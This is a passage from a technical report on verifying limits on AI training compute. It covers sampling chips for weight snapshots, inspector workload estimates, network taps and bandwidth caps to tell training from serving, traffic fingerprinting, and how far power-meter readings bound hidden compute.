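The chip must also have logged a snapshot of the run. Let *f* be the average number of snapshots per chip per day. If the auditor inspects every *M* days, the chance that a chip in the run took no snapshot during that period is e^(−*fM*), the standard result for random events at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). With one snapshot every ten days and an inspection every 30 days, that chance is 5%. Multiplying the chance that the chip took part by the chance that it has a snapshot gives *q*, the chance that inspecting one chip exposes the run:

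*q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × [1 − e^(−f × M)]*

The chance that a sample of *s* chips misses the run is (1 − *q*)^*s*. The auditor draws a new sample every *M* days, so there are *T* ÷ *M* samples during the run. To detect the run with probability *p*, the chance that all of them miss it must be no more than 1 − *p*. Solving for *s* gives Shavit's Equation 1:

*s = [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)] × (M ÷ T)*

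One intermediate line in the paper's appendix instead gives the chance of finding the run in every round, but the final equation is correct. The equation is slightly conservative because it uses the 5% figure for every round, even though a chip that has worked on the run for two months will almost certainly have logged a snapshot.

Taking snapshots every day instead of every ten days would reduce the required sample by only about 5%. Taking them every 100 days would make it nearly four times as large, because most chips in the run would have no snapshot after the first month.

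### One entry from Shavit's table

Shavit gives sample sizes for several past and hypothetical models, including one with 280 billion weights that would take 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just under the EU threshold. For an operator with 100,000 H100s, 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of detecting that training run.

An H100 running at about 10^15 FLOP/s does 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP per day, so the run needs about 115,000 chip-days. That equals 314 chips running continuously for a year, or 0.31% of the fleet. Because 5% of chips have no snapshot, *q* is slightly lower, at 0.298%. The auditor then needs log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − 0.00298) = 771 inspections over the year, or about 63 every 30 days.

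The table's caption gives *T* as 30 days, but the published figure follows from a 365-day run and a 30-day inspection period. A 30-day run would give 758. The two figures are close because a longer run occupies fewer chips but goes through more rounds of inspection. Shavit found that making a run up to 100 times longer reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%.

Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help the operator either. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s takes about 1.16 million chip-days, which leaves about 116,000 snapshots if each chip produces one every ten days on average. If 12,900 chips do the work in 90 days, they average nine snapshots each, and nearly all have at least one. If 116,000 chips do it in ten days, they average only one each, but about 73,000 have at least one, so a random draw is far more likely to include a chip with a snapshot.

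The formula simplifies for runs that use a small share of the fleet. With the same snapshot rate, inspection period and detection chance, the number of inspections needed per year is about 2.4 times the number of threshold-sized runs the whole fleet could complete in a year. The 100,000 H100s in the example could complete about 318 such runs, which again gives roughly 770 inspections.

### Why the guarantee starts at twice the threshold

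Only snapshots taken after the first *H* operations prove a violation, so a run that ends just above the threshold has hardly any time to produce one. Equation 1 therefore applies to a run that continues for at least another *H* operations after passing the threshold, and *T* is the time this second part takes.

Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a run uses 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP on 12,900 H100s at full speed. The run is over the limit only during its last nine days, and 59% of its chips take a snapshot in that time. If these chips belong to a fleet of 200,000 and the auditor inspects 12 chips from the fleet soon after the run ends, the chance of finding a snapshot from those nine days is about 37%.

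Shavit argues that missing a run that exceeds the limit by less than a factor of two may not matter much, because additional compute improves a model less and less. That is reasonable for a treaty, but a law that imposes duties at exactly 10^26 FLOP needs a closer check. The auditor can halve *H*, which roughly doubles the sample. A snapshot would then show only that the run had passed 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the auditor would need the transcript to find the run's final total.

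### A fleet of 200,000 chips

Suppose the operator owns 200,000 H100s, and the auditor wants a 90% chance of catching a run whose last 10^26 FLOP take 90 days. At full utilisation, the work needs about 12,900 chips, or 6.4% of the fleet. Equation 1 gives about 12 inspections every 30 days, or 37 over the 90 days. For a 99% chance, the auditor would need twice as many.

At a more realistic 40% utilisation, the run needs 32,200 chips to finish in the same time, and the sample falls to about five chips every 30 days. Shavit assumes full utilisation to be cautious, since an unusually efficient run is harder to find. But his figure for peak chip speed is for 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic, the run needs half as many chips, so the auditor needs a sample about twice as large.

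Newer chips have the same effect. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates the GB200, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, at 2.53 times the H100's peak speed. Blackwell is a better comparison for fleets now in use than its successor, Rubin, because NVIDIA had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts Google's TPU7x at about 2.3 times the H100. These ratios are for 8-bit arithmetic but are usually similar at 16 bits.

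| 200,000 chips of one type | Chips needed at full utilisation | Inspections per 30 days | The same at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 12,900 | 12 | 5 |
| H100, 8-bit | 6,400 | 25 | 10 |
| TPU7x, 16-bit | 5,600 | 29 | 11 |
| GB200, 16-bit | 5,100 | 31 | 12 |

If an operator replaces every H100 with a GB200, the auditor therefore has to inspect about two and a half times as many chips. If the operator buys only enough GB200s to match the old fleet's total speed, about 79,000, the auditor still needs 12 inspections. The sample needed for a fixed threshold depends on the fleet's total computing power, so it has to grow as operators expand or upgrade their fleets.

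### Chips from the same rack

Equation 1 assumes that each inspection is an independent draw with the same odds. This is very nearly true if the auditor chooses every chip at random from the whole fleet, even if the hidden run fills complete racks. The assumption fails if the auditor chooses chips in groups, which is tempting because one visit to a rack gives access to 72 chips.

In the GB200 fleet, the run fills about 71 of 2,778 racks. If an inspector picks one rack at random and checks all 72 of its chips, the chance that the rack belongs to the run is about 2.5%. If it doesn't, none of the chips will have a snapshot of the run. Checking a single chip gives a 2.4% chance of finding the run, so checking the other 71 in the rack barely raises it. If the inspector instead picks 72 chips at random from the whole fleet, the chance of finding the run in one round is 83%.

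Each round of inspection should cover all the buildings and pods in proportion to how many chips each holds, with no more than one chip per rack. Sampling from different racks isn't enough if they are all in one building, because the run may be in another. Suppose the operator has four buildings of equal size and keeps the run in one of them. An inspector who visits one building at random has at most a 25% chance of finding the run, however many chips they sample there. Three visits, with the building chosen at random each time, raise the limit to only 58%.

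The next round should sample from the full list of chips again. If inspectors skipped chips they had recently checked, the operator could move the run to those chips. Sampling from the full list adds travel, and a neutral inspection site would receive trays from many places.

A larger sample also can't correct a weakness in the transcript check, because all the chips in a run share one transcript. If the operator has a 20% chance of passing off a forged transcript, an auditor with a 90% chance of finding a snapshot has only a 72% chance of exposing the run. Inspecting more chips could raise this to 80% at most.

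### Using the assignment records

The auditor can use the operator's records of which jobs ran on which chips to target some of the sample. Suppose the records show that 150,000 of the GB200s were working on large declared runs, while the other 50,000 were idle or had small jobs. A hidden run of 5,100 chips would take up a tenth of the smaller group, so about eight inspections there every 30 days give a 90% chance of finding it.

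However, the operator could have listed the hidden run's chips under one of the declared runs. Those chips would make up only 3.4% of the larger group, and the declared runs would seem only slightly less efficient. The auditor needs about 23 inspections in this group for the same 90% chance, so the records don't reduce the total of 31, but they let the auditor concentrate on suspicious groups. For example, about 15 inspections among the 50,000 chips would raise the chance of finding a hidden run there to 99%.

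The records also make every snapshot more useful. If they list a chip as idle on 10 April but the chip's log contains weights from that day, the records are false. The auditor can find this contradiction long before the hidden run reaches the legal threshold, instead of having to wait until it reaches twice the threshold.

This works only if the operator submits the history before it learns which chips the auditor has chosen. Otherwise, the operator could change the entries for those chips. Shavit's procedure follows a similar order. The operator regularly reports the hashes from its chips' logs along with hashed transcripts, and the verifier then chooses which chips' logs inspectors will check.

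### Inspecting the world's chips

Shavit also estimated the work for an international body that monitors every AI chip. He assumed a future stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. He expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 a year, so the body would need about 232 inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

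The number of chips has already passed his assumption. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025. But the chips were slower on average than he assumed. NVIDIA had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s, about two-thirds of total capacity, so the world's stock was equivalent to about 20 million H100s, while his assumption was equivalent to 30 million.

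According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, the stock tripled in 2025, which means about 13 million H100-equivalents were added that year. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 per year. If this continued through 2026, about 33 million more would be added that year, bringing the stock to about 53 million by the end of 2026.

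| World stock in H100-equivalents | Inspections a year for a run of about 10^25 FLOP | Inspectors | Inspectors for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million (Shavit's assumption) | 232,000 | 232 | 23 |
| 20 million (end of 2025) | 154,000 | 154 | 15 |
| 53 million (projection for the end of 2026) | 410,000 | 410 | 41 |

These are rough figures. Epoch AI counts chips that are ready for installation, whether or not they are in use, and doesn't subtract retired chips or include those from smaller designers. The table also assumes 16-bit arithmetic at full utilisation. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double the number of inspections, while 40% utilisation would cut it to about two-fifths, so together they nearly cancel out.

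The number of inspectors needed depends just as much on how many chips each one can check. A thousand chips a year is about four per working day, which seems feasible if operators send the chips to a central site but optimistic if inspectors have to travel between data centres. The estimate also leaves out the work of checking transcripts. At one snapshot every ten days, 232,000 inspected chips would have about 700,000 snapshots from the preceding 30 days alone. Shavit suggests that companies practise inspections with nonprofits and government bodies, partly to get better cost estimates.

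### When several owners pool their chips

Several owners can each contribute a small part of their fleet to one run. Suppose five companies with 200,000 H100s each contribute about 2,600 chips to the 10^26 FLOP run. If an auditor inspects only one company at the usual 12 chips every 30 days, the chance of detection over 90 days falls from about 90% to 36%. If auditors inspect all five at that rate, the chance is about 89%, because a snapshot from any company leads to the transcript of the whole run.

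Small owners are a bigger problem. A company with 2,000 H100s couldn't complete 10^26 FLOP in a year even at full utilisation, so an auditor looking for runs of that size would have no reason to inspect it. But 100 such companies have 200,000 chips in total, and they could share a run if the links between their sites were fast enough. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one large operator and sampling from their combined stock. The 100 companies would still need only about 12 inspections in total every 30 days, but every company's chips would have to be eligible for selection.

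Even an honest developer may use chips from several owners. Epoch AI reports that cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX/xAI and CoreWeave in 2026. An auditor who samples by owner therefore has to combine the results across owners for each developer.

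Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Agreements with these five companies would give an auditor access to that capacity, but the remaining 29%, equivalent to nearly 6 million H100s, is far more than a run of 10^26 FLOP needs. An auditor who sampled only the five companies' chips could not detect a run that took place entirely on other owners' chips.

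*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an agreement that would close most of this gap by locating and monitoring every cluster of significant size. Violators might still have small secret data centres, but training takes so much compute that they would probably want to use the larger, monitored clusters. If they did, the chips they used there would be part of the sample.

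## What network traffic reveals, and where to measure it

Inspectors who sample chips learn what individual accelerators held in memory. An auditor can also measure the traffic between chips, without taking any chips out of service. During training, the copies of the model must combine their gradients at every step. Copies that serve users receive prompts and return answers independently, so they could run on different continents.

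### Training against serving

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published their report, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, in July. At 2 bytes per gradient, a copy of the model sends 1.34 TB in every training step and receives the same amount. If a step takes 10 seconds, the traffic in both directions is about 2.6 × 10^11 bytes per second, which they simplify to 10^11.

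The estimate for serving assumes a group of 72 GPUs, each processing up to about 10,000 tokens per second. At that rate and 2 bytes per token, the group exchanges about 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second with the outside, roughly 100,000 times less than in training.

That estimate counts only the tokens. Many services send each token to the user as soon as the model produces it, wrapped in labels and formatting. In an example from the researcher Naci Cankaya, OpenAI's format uses 228 characters to send the single token "Hello". If the software adds this wrapper inside the group, serving traffic rises to about 160 MB/s and the gap shrinks to a factor of roughly 1,000. An auditor could still easily tell the two apart, but a threshold based on bare tokens would raise false alarms.

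### Measuring points from the edge to the rack

A network tap is a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing along a link. Where the auditor installs it determines what it can capture.

| Measuring point | What a tap captures | What it misses | Type of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links leaving the building | Prompts, answers, staff logins, downloads | Work whose inputs and results stay inside | Fibre |
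| Storage network | Datasets, model loading, checkpoints | Undeclared use of a model already in memory | Mostly fibre |
| Links between pods | Gradients passing between copies of the model | A run that fits in one pod | Fibre |
| Links between racks in a pod | Exchanges between parts of one model | Exchanges within a rack | Fibre, often of a kind that is hard to split |
| Links inside a rack | Tensor-parallel exchanges | Calculations within each chip | Copper |

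All traffic with the outside world must cross the edge of the building, while internal traffic may stay within a rack or a pod. A tap on the links between racks therefore captures traffic that leaves a rack, but not traffic between chips in the same rack.

A Google pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips, running at 40% of the peak speed given earlier, would complete 10^26 FLOP in about 140 days without sending any gradients outside it. Nacicankaya concludes that, without taps inside such a pod, an auditor would have to rely on the storage network and the outside links.

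On fibre, the tap can be passive. A splitter diverts a small share of the light to a monitoring device, and the rest continues without delay. This weakens the signal on the working link, and not every link has enough light to spare. Single-mode fibre, which has a very narrow core and suits longer distances, can usually lose 10% of its light. Multimode fibre, which has a wider core and is common inside pods, can lose only 5%, and only if the cables run directly between devices instead of through patch panels.

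These figures are for a typical link. In Meta's data centres, measured light levels at the receivers already vary widely, so Nacicankaya expects even a 10% split to cause measurably more failures across a large fleet. Google's pods have less light to spare because each fibre carries signals in both directions, and both the parts that separate those signals and the optical switches absorb some of the light.

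Copper links carry electrical signals, so an auditor cannot tap them with an optical splitter. The auditor would need either a switch chip that copies some of its traffic to a monitoring port, or a device that reads the signal and retransmits it, adding a delay of about 60 nanoseconds or more. Both options require the manufacturers' help, and nacicankaya expects at least a year of work before production could start. Until then, an auditor cannot monitor the traffic among the 72 accelerators in a GB200 rack. NVIDIA's planned NVL576 system would put more of a run's traffic on copper.

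### What the taps would cost

The estimates nacicankaya published in April 2026 cover equipment only, not the physical security needed to stop an operator from running a cable around the tap. For the outside links, they assume that a unit of 256 H100s serving DeepSeek's models sends out about 0.77 Gb/s. At that rate, a site with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 Gb/s. Even if the real traffic were 100 times larger, about 150 programmable chips and 300 optical transceivers could handle it. They would cost $885,000, just under 0.01% of the $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs.

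Taps on the optical links between accelerators would add about 0.2–1.5% to the data centre's cost. The lower figure is for links between units, which can carry 205 Tb/s per unit, far too much to record in full. The design puts a splitter on every fibre and uses an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen fibre at a time to the recording equipment. Sampling 0.01% of the traffic would require about $25,000 of equipment for a $12 million unit. Deeper in the network, the main extra cost is replacing multimode equipment, which adds about 1% in an existing cluster but only about 0.1% if the operator orders suitable parts from the start.

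Even such a small sample is useful because a block of gradients contains enough values to identify one step of one run, much as a weight snapshot does. The operator can't predict which fibre the switch will select. A hash of the sample would match only if the verifier could repeat the calculation exactly, so Nacicankaya suggests that the taps could store the sampled values instead.

For the storage network, the main text gives a cost of 0.3–0.5% and an appendix gives 0.6–0.75%, though the component prices in the appendix add up to the lower range. Storage taps could be particularly useful for checking a declared training run. If a tap hashes each checkpoint as the servers save it, the verifier gets an independent record of when those weights existed, which is required for the training transcript.

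Supply may be a bigger obstacle than price. Auditors would need about 390,000 optical switches to sample one level of the accelerator network across 15 million H100-equivalents, which nacicankaya assumes is the world's total stock. Manufacturers shipped about 10,000 switches in 2023, and forecasters expected just over 50,000 a year by 2029. The proposed rollout therefore starts with outside links, continues with storage, and adds taps between accelerators over several years.

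### Counting bytes

The least intrusive way to monitor traffic is to record how many bytes cross a link and when. Network cards already have counters for this, and the counts reveal neither prompts nor weights. The counters also work on encrypted links, because encryption hides the content of a message but not its approximate size.

A regular pattern of large data exchanges can show that a cluster is training, but gradient traffic is a poor measure of training compute. Each copy of the model sends its gradients once per step, however many tokens it has processed, so doubling the tokens per step doubles the compute per step but leaves the gradient traffic per step unchanged.

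Pipeline traffic grows with the number of tokens. In Llama 3.1 405B's layout, about 33 kB per token crosses each boundary between groups of layers. Over the whole run, about 510 petabytes would cross each boundary in the forward direction. An auditor could divide the forward traffic measured at one boundary by 33 kB and compare the result with the declared number of tokens. Utilisation could then be calculated from this independent token count.

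The auditor would need to know the number format and layout, and whether the chips send any results more than once. The boundaries would also have to lie on links where the auditor can count bytes. None of the prototypes described here attempts this calculation. A byte count alone also can't show which model the chips were training.

### Capping bandwidth

The operator can also limit traffic to a level high enough for serving but far too low for efficient training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart (2025), describes pods with fast links between a small number of chips and very slow links to everything else. Prompts and answers can pass quickly, but a large training run across many pods might take 100 times as long. This is more intrusive than counting because it restricts how the operator can use its own hardware, although the verifier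 still learns nothing about the content.

In the DeepSeek-R1 example, each copy has to send 1.34 TB of gradients per step. With a limit of 1 MB/s, this would take about 16 days instead of a few seconds. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, an undated design brief from a verification company, proposes a higher limit of 125 MB/s in each direction for a rack of 72 GPUs. At that rate, the same exchange would take about three hours.

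Lucid Computing derives its limit from the most traffic that a rack might need for serving. It estimates that a rack can read about 450,000 tokens per second and write about 100,000. At those rates, text prompts need at most 5–6 MB/s, including formatting, while image-heavy requests need 30–60 MB/s. The limit is at least twice the highest of these estimates. The estimates come from an appendix that an AI system generated, and the company has not built the design or had anyone try to defeat it.

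A bandwidth limit between pods doesn't prevent training inside one, so the size of the pod matters as much as the limit. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, a rack of 72 GB200s would need more than four years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, while a full Google pod would need two weeks. A bandwidth limit could therefore keep GB200 racks well below the threshold, but the same limit around a whole Google pod would do little to stop a training run from reaching it.

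### MIRI's prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a bandwidth limit on two rented servers joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. Each server had two A100s, NVIDIA GPUs from 2020. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller mixture-of-experts model across all four GPUs to represent forbidden work, and generated text, images and short videos to represent permitted work.

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
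|---|---|
| Training either model | 2–3 GB/s |
| Generating text | About 10 kB/s on average |
| Generating images | Bursts of up to about 0.7 MB/s |
| Proposed limit | 1 MB/s |

The training figures are averages, but one graph in the report shows about 1 GB/s. The researchers used a method in which each GPU stores only part of the weights and fetches the rest as needed, so the traffic includes weights as well as gradients. Video generation caused less traffic than image generation because the GPUs took much longer to produce each file.

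Starting a model exceeded the limit even for permitted work, because the servers first had to load its weights. The 70-billion-weight text model takes up 140 GB at 16-bit precision and would take about 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts, judging total traffic over a longer period, or using a trusted server to check the weights before loading them. Loading weights moves data mainly in one direction, which helps distinguish it from a gradient exchange.

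The software recorded traffic every 15 seconds, too infrequently to show individual exchanges, so it also raised an alarm when more than 2 GB crossed the link in an hour. This is stricter than the 1 MB/s limit, which allows 3.6 GB per hour. An hour of image generation at its peak rate would trigger the alarm. The test used only about one image request every two seconds, so a busy service would need a higher limit.

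The experiment's setup differed greatly from a production cluster with thousands of chips. The GPUs in each server communicated through an ordinary internal connection instead of NVLink, and the models were small enough to fit on one or two GPUs. The software also ran on the operator's own servers, where the operator could falsify the readings. The tests did not cover non-AI work such as weather simulation, or a developer's own experiments, which take up much of its computing.

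Amodo Design built another prototype in 2026, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe only briefly. It limits each server tray's bandwidth using data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors, so the limiter doesn't run on the server's main processor. The report says the limiter worked, but gives no measurements from training or serving. Amodo and another company, Ulyssean, have also built prototype taps that copy traffic from the cables.

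Training methods that communicate less often weaken the signal that both byte counts and bandwidth limits depend on.

### Fingerprinting the content

Taps can also record the data that crosses the links. The verifier needs only hashes of this data, and the operator can keep the originals. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* lists claims that such records could support, for example that an operator serves only approved models or that no unreported training takes place.

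*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design, which covers the cluster's outside links. It puts a device between the point where encryption from the outside world ends and the data centre's internal network. Cameras or other physical checks must ensure that the cluster has no other outside connection.

Each data packet has a header, which tells the network where to deliver it. Some header fields can contain almost any number, so an operator could use them to send hidden messages. When a packet arrives, the device first replaces the numbers in these fields with random ones that neither party can choose alone. It keeps a table of the replacements so that replies still reach the right program.

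The timing of packets could also carry hidden messages. To prevent this, the device holds packets for about 10–100 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule. Chatbot users would hardly notice this delay, but it would severely slow exchanges between accelerators. This is one reason the design suits outside links better than internal ones.

The device then calculates a hash of the packets' contents and sends it to the verifier. One hash can cover many packets. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets of one token each. If the first answer has 120 tokens and the second has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The operator has to store the prompts, the answers, and a record of which parts each hash covers.

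Later, the verifier chooses a hash to check. The operator sends the matching prompts and answers to a separate facility, which reruns the declared model, reassembles the 150 packets and calculates their hash. If the new hash matches, the record is consistent with the declared work. We discuss who can trust the device and the facility later, with the other measuring equipment.

The verifier can check a small random sample of the records. If 0.1% of them are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic the site has. But a hidden training run might leave far fewer false records. A site with 100,000 GPUs could send out 1,260 petabytes a year, so a single transfer of a finished 1 TB model would be less than a millionth of the total. Random checks would almost certainly miss it, so the verifier would also need to screen all the traffic for unusual transfers.

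Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the disks to store a year of this traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the site. Storing a separate hash for every packet would take another 200 petabytes, while storing one for every 150 packets would take just over one petabyte. If a hash covered only one token, the verifier could work out an answer by hashing every possible token and comparing the results. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or covering many packets with one hash.

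So far, this design exists only on paper and in a slow software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 Mb/s, while a 100,000-GPU site might send 320 Gb/s. Cankaya and colleagues point to earlier devices that clean packet headers at 100 Gb/s, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of taps to record trading traffic. But nobody has yet combined these functions in a working device for an AI cluster.

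The main remaining weakness is the tolerance for small numerical differences, which an operator could use to hide data in the answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that up to 40 Mb/s of hidden data could leave a fully occupied cluster of 200,000 GPUs, enough to extract a 1 TB model in less than three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would remove most of this capacity. DeepSeek has released software that does this with its V4 model, reportedly with little loss of speed.

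Fingerprints of traffic on the outside links are more useful for checking serving than training. A declared training run may send little out of the building until it ends, so an auditor can't use these links to verify its steps or measure its compute. The fingerprints still help indirectly, because if the records confirm that serving users took up 80% of a cluster's computing time, only 20% remains for any hidden run. To check the training itself, an auditor still needs checkpoints from the storage network or samples of the gradients.

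Encryption inside the data centre can make network traffic harder to check. Operators usually hold the keys and can give them to the verifier later. But NVIDIA is developing systems in which secure hardware hides the keys even from the operator. The verifier could then match the hashes but not decrypt the data behind them.

### Serving that spans many chips

Separate copies of a served model work independently, as the comparison between training and serving assumes. But a single large copy may fill many servers, and the traffic between those servers can be very heavy. DeepSeek reported spreading its V3 and R1 models over four servers to read prompts and 18 to write answers, with eight GPUs per server.

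For a rough estimate of this traffic, suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 60 expert layers and sends 7,000 numbers to each of eight experts in every layer. At one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, each token causes about 10 MB of traffic. DeepSeek's servers each generated 14,800 tokens per second, so the traffic would be nearly 19 GB/s per GPU. In the DeepSeek-R1 training example, gradient traffic was only about 1.9 GB/s per GPU in each direction. An auditor who treated heavy traffic between these servers as a sign of training would therefore wrongly accuse an honest service of training.

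The servers that process prompts also have to send their intermediate results to the servers that generate the answers, and these results are much larger than the prompts. The auditor therefore has to measure traffic outside the whole serving group, where it consists mainly of prompts and answers. In DeepSeek's arrangement, that group has at least 22 servers with 176 GPUs. It has about as much computing power as a rack of 72 GB200s, so it would also need more than four years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The premise can still hold for serving on this scale, but only if the auditor draws the boundary around the whole group. MIRI's prototype could not test this because it ran models on only one or two GPUs.

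### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to identify from network traffic because most of the chips in a run may be generating attempts at tasks, which is the same work as serving users. Only the chips that train on those attempts exchange gradients, so a traffic monitor could classify most of the computing as serving. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test their method on reinforcement learning and say it may not work there.

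In a reinforcement learning run, the regular transfers of new weights to the generating chips cause heavy traffic. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B at 8-bit precision, each transfer would take nearly five days under a 1 MB/s limit and 54 minutes under Lucid Computing's limit. But any practical limit needs an exception for loading models, and a transfer of new weights looks much like that. An auditor should also record how often each pod loads weights, because a reinforcement learning run replaces its weights repeatedly, while an ordinary service may keep the same model for weeks.

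Comparing the tokens the pods produce with the tokens that leave the building would give further evidence. Answers for users leave the building, but attempts generated for reinforcement learning go to the training chips, which are often on the same site. If the pods produce 100 million tokens per second and the outside links carry only 10 million, the operator has to explain the other 90 million. Some may come from software agents, safety tests or the production of synthetic data, so the difference doesn't prove that the operator was training a model. But the auditor can use it to determine how much of the apparent serving to check against the job records.

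## What power draw and chip counters reveal

An auditor can also measure the electricity the chips draw, or read the counters in which each chip records its own activity. These readings can help establish how much computing the chips did and whether it was training or something else. Total energy is more useful for estimating the amount, because every operation uses energy. To recognise the kind of work, the auditor needs readings taken at least once a second.

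### From megawatts to FLOP

Suppose a site's meter shows an average of 100 megawatts over 90 days. If the site has only H100s, and each accounts for 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers, network and cooling, the site can power about 71,000 of them. With 16-bit arithmetic and an MFU (the share of peak speed that goes into the model's arithmetic) of 40%, they could do about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP in that time.

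The assumed 1.4 kW per chip is close to what the manufacturer's rating implies once the site's other equipment is included. According to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026), a server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kW, or about 1.28 kW per chip, and computing equipment can take up to 90% of a site's power. But servers rarely draw their rated power. The paper cites another team's measurements, in which such a server peaked at 8.4 kW during training. This lowers the site's power per chip to about 1.17 kW, so the same 100 megawatts could have run 86,000 chips. An auditor who wants an upper limit on compute should therefore use the lowest realistic power per chip rather than the rating.

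| Assumptions for 100 MW over 90 days | Chips | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at 1.4 kW, 20% MFU | 71,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| H100 at 1.4 kW, 40% MFU | 71,000 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| H100 at 1.4 kW, 60% MFU | 71,000 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| H100 at 1.17 kW, 40% MFU | 86,000 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| GB200 at 2.3 kW, 40% MFU | 43,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| H100 at 1.4 kW, full 16-bit peak | 71,000 | 5.5 × 10^26 |
| H100 at 1.4 kW, full 8-bit peak | 71,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 |

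The GB200 row uses the 1.2 megawatts that NVIDIA's reference plan gives for 576 accelerators, plus the same allowance for cooling. These chips do about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per unit of energy as H100s at 1.4 kW. If a site has both types, one meter for the whole building can't show how much energy each type used. The auditor then has to allow for a range of 2.2 to 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the same MFU, unless the chip count or separate meters narrow it. Storage servers and ordinary processors add more uncertainty because they use energy without doing training arithmetic.

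Baker and colleagues would avoid part of this problem by metering only the AI chips. The verifier would multiply the chips' power draw by the number of operations they do per unit of energy to estimate operations per second. However, that efficiency depends on the chips' temperature, cooling and wear, and some of the power goes into moving data or leaks away, so finding the right value is not straightforward.

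Even the wide range in the table can rule out some runs. A site of H100s that averaged less than about 7.5 megawatts over 90 days couldn't have reached 10^26 FLOP, even with 8-bit arithmetic at full speed. Meter readings can't show that the 100-megawatt site stayed below the limit, because an H100 run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days at 40% MFU needs about 45 megawatts, and the site had enough energy for two such runs.

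### How much hidden work a meter can miss

Energy per operation depends partly on what a chip is calculating, but these estimates treat it as fixed for each type of chip. Transistors use energy when they switch, and they switch less for short numbers and for data with many zeros. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on an A100 in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* The number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, and the values of the data changed it by a factor of 1.88. Where the data sat in memory changed it by only 4%, though they expect a larger effect for work that depends heavily on memory.

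They then asked how much undeclared work could go unnoticed if a verifier trusts the meter and knows which work the operator declared. The verifier can't object to a reading that the declared work might explain, so it has to allow for the most energy that work could have used. If the work really used less, the difference could have paid for something else:

*hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation*

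An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Suppose the declared work takes up 42% of this capacity, or 131 trillion operations per second. In the tests, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so at the declared rate the uncertainty in energy per operation comes to 143 watts. The power the chip draws apart from its calculations adds 41 watts. These 184 watts could power about 360 trillion of the least energy-intensive 8-bit operations per second, which is 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The chip could just fit them into its unused capacity, because it does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit.

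This worst case assumes that every uncertainty is at its extreme at once and that the hidden work is multiplying zeros, which would be useless. In a test on a second A100, the researchers found that at least 41% of the chip's capacity could go unnoticed. The verifier can lower the limit by learning more about the work.

| What the verifier knows or assumes, added row by row | Largest hidden work, as a share of capacity |
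|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work uses, from repeating it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as a real model's calculations | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead varied less | 0.059 |

The second row requires the verifier to know the clock speed the operator ran the chip at, since a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage and more energy per operation. No verifier can yet read the clock reliably from outside, and without it the limit stays at about 1. The researchers also assumed, rather than measured, how closely the verifier's hardware would match the operator's. For the third row, they measured part of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, in two configurations. Other useful work might take less energy.

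Kimpson and colleagues give no formula for a whole site. For illustration only, 0.41 of the 16-bit capacity of the 71,000 H100s would be about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days, and 0.059 would be about 3 × 10^25. The first is more than twice the US threshold, and the second is still above the EU's. Energy measurements can support the other checks on a declared run but aren't precise enough to replace those checks.

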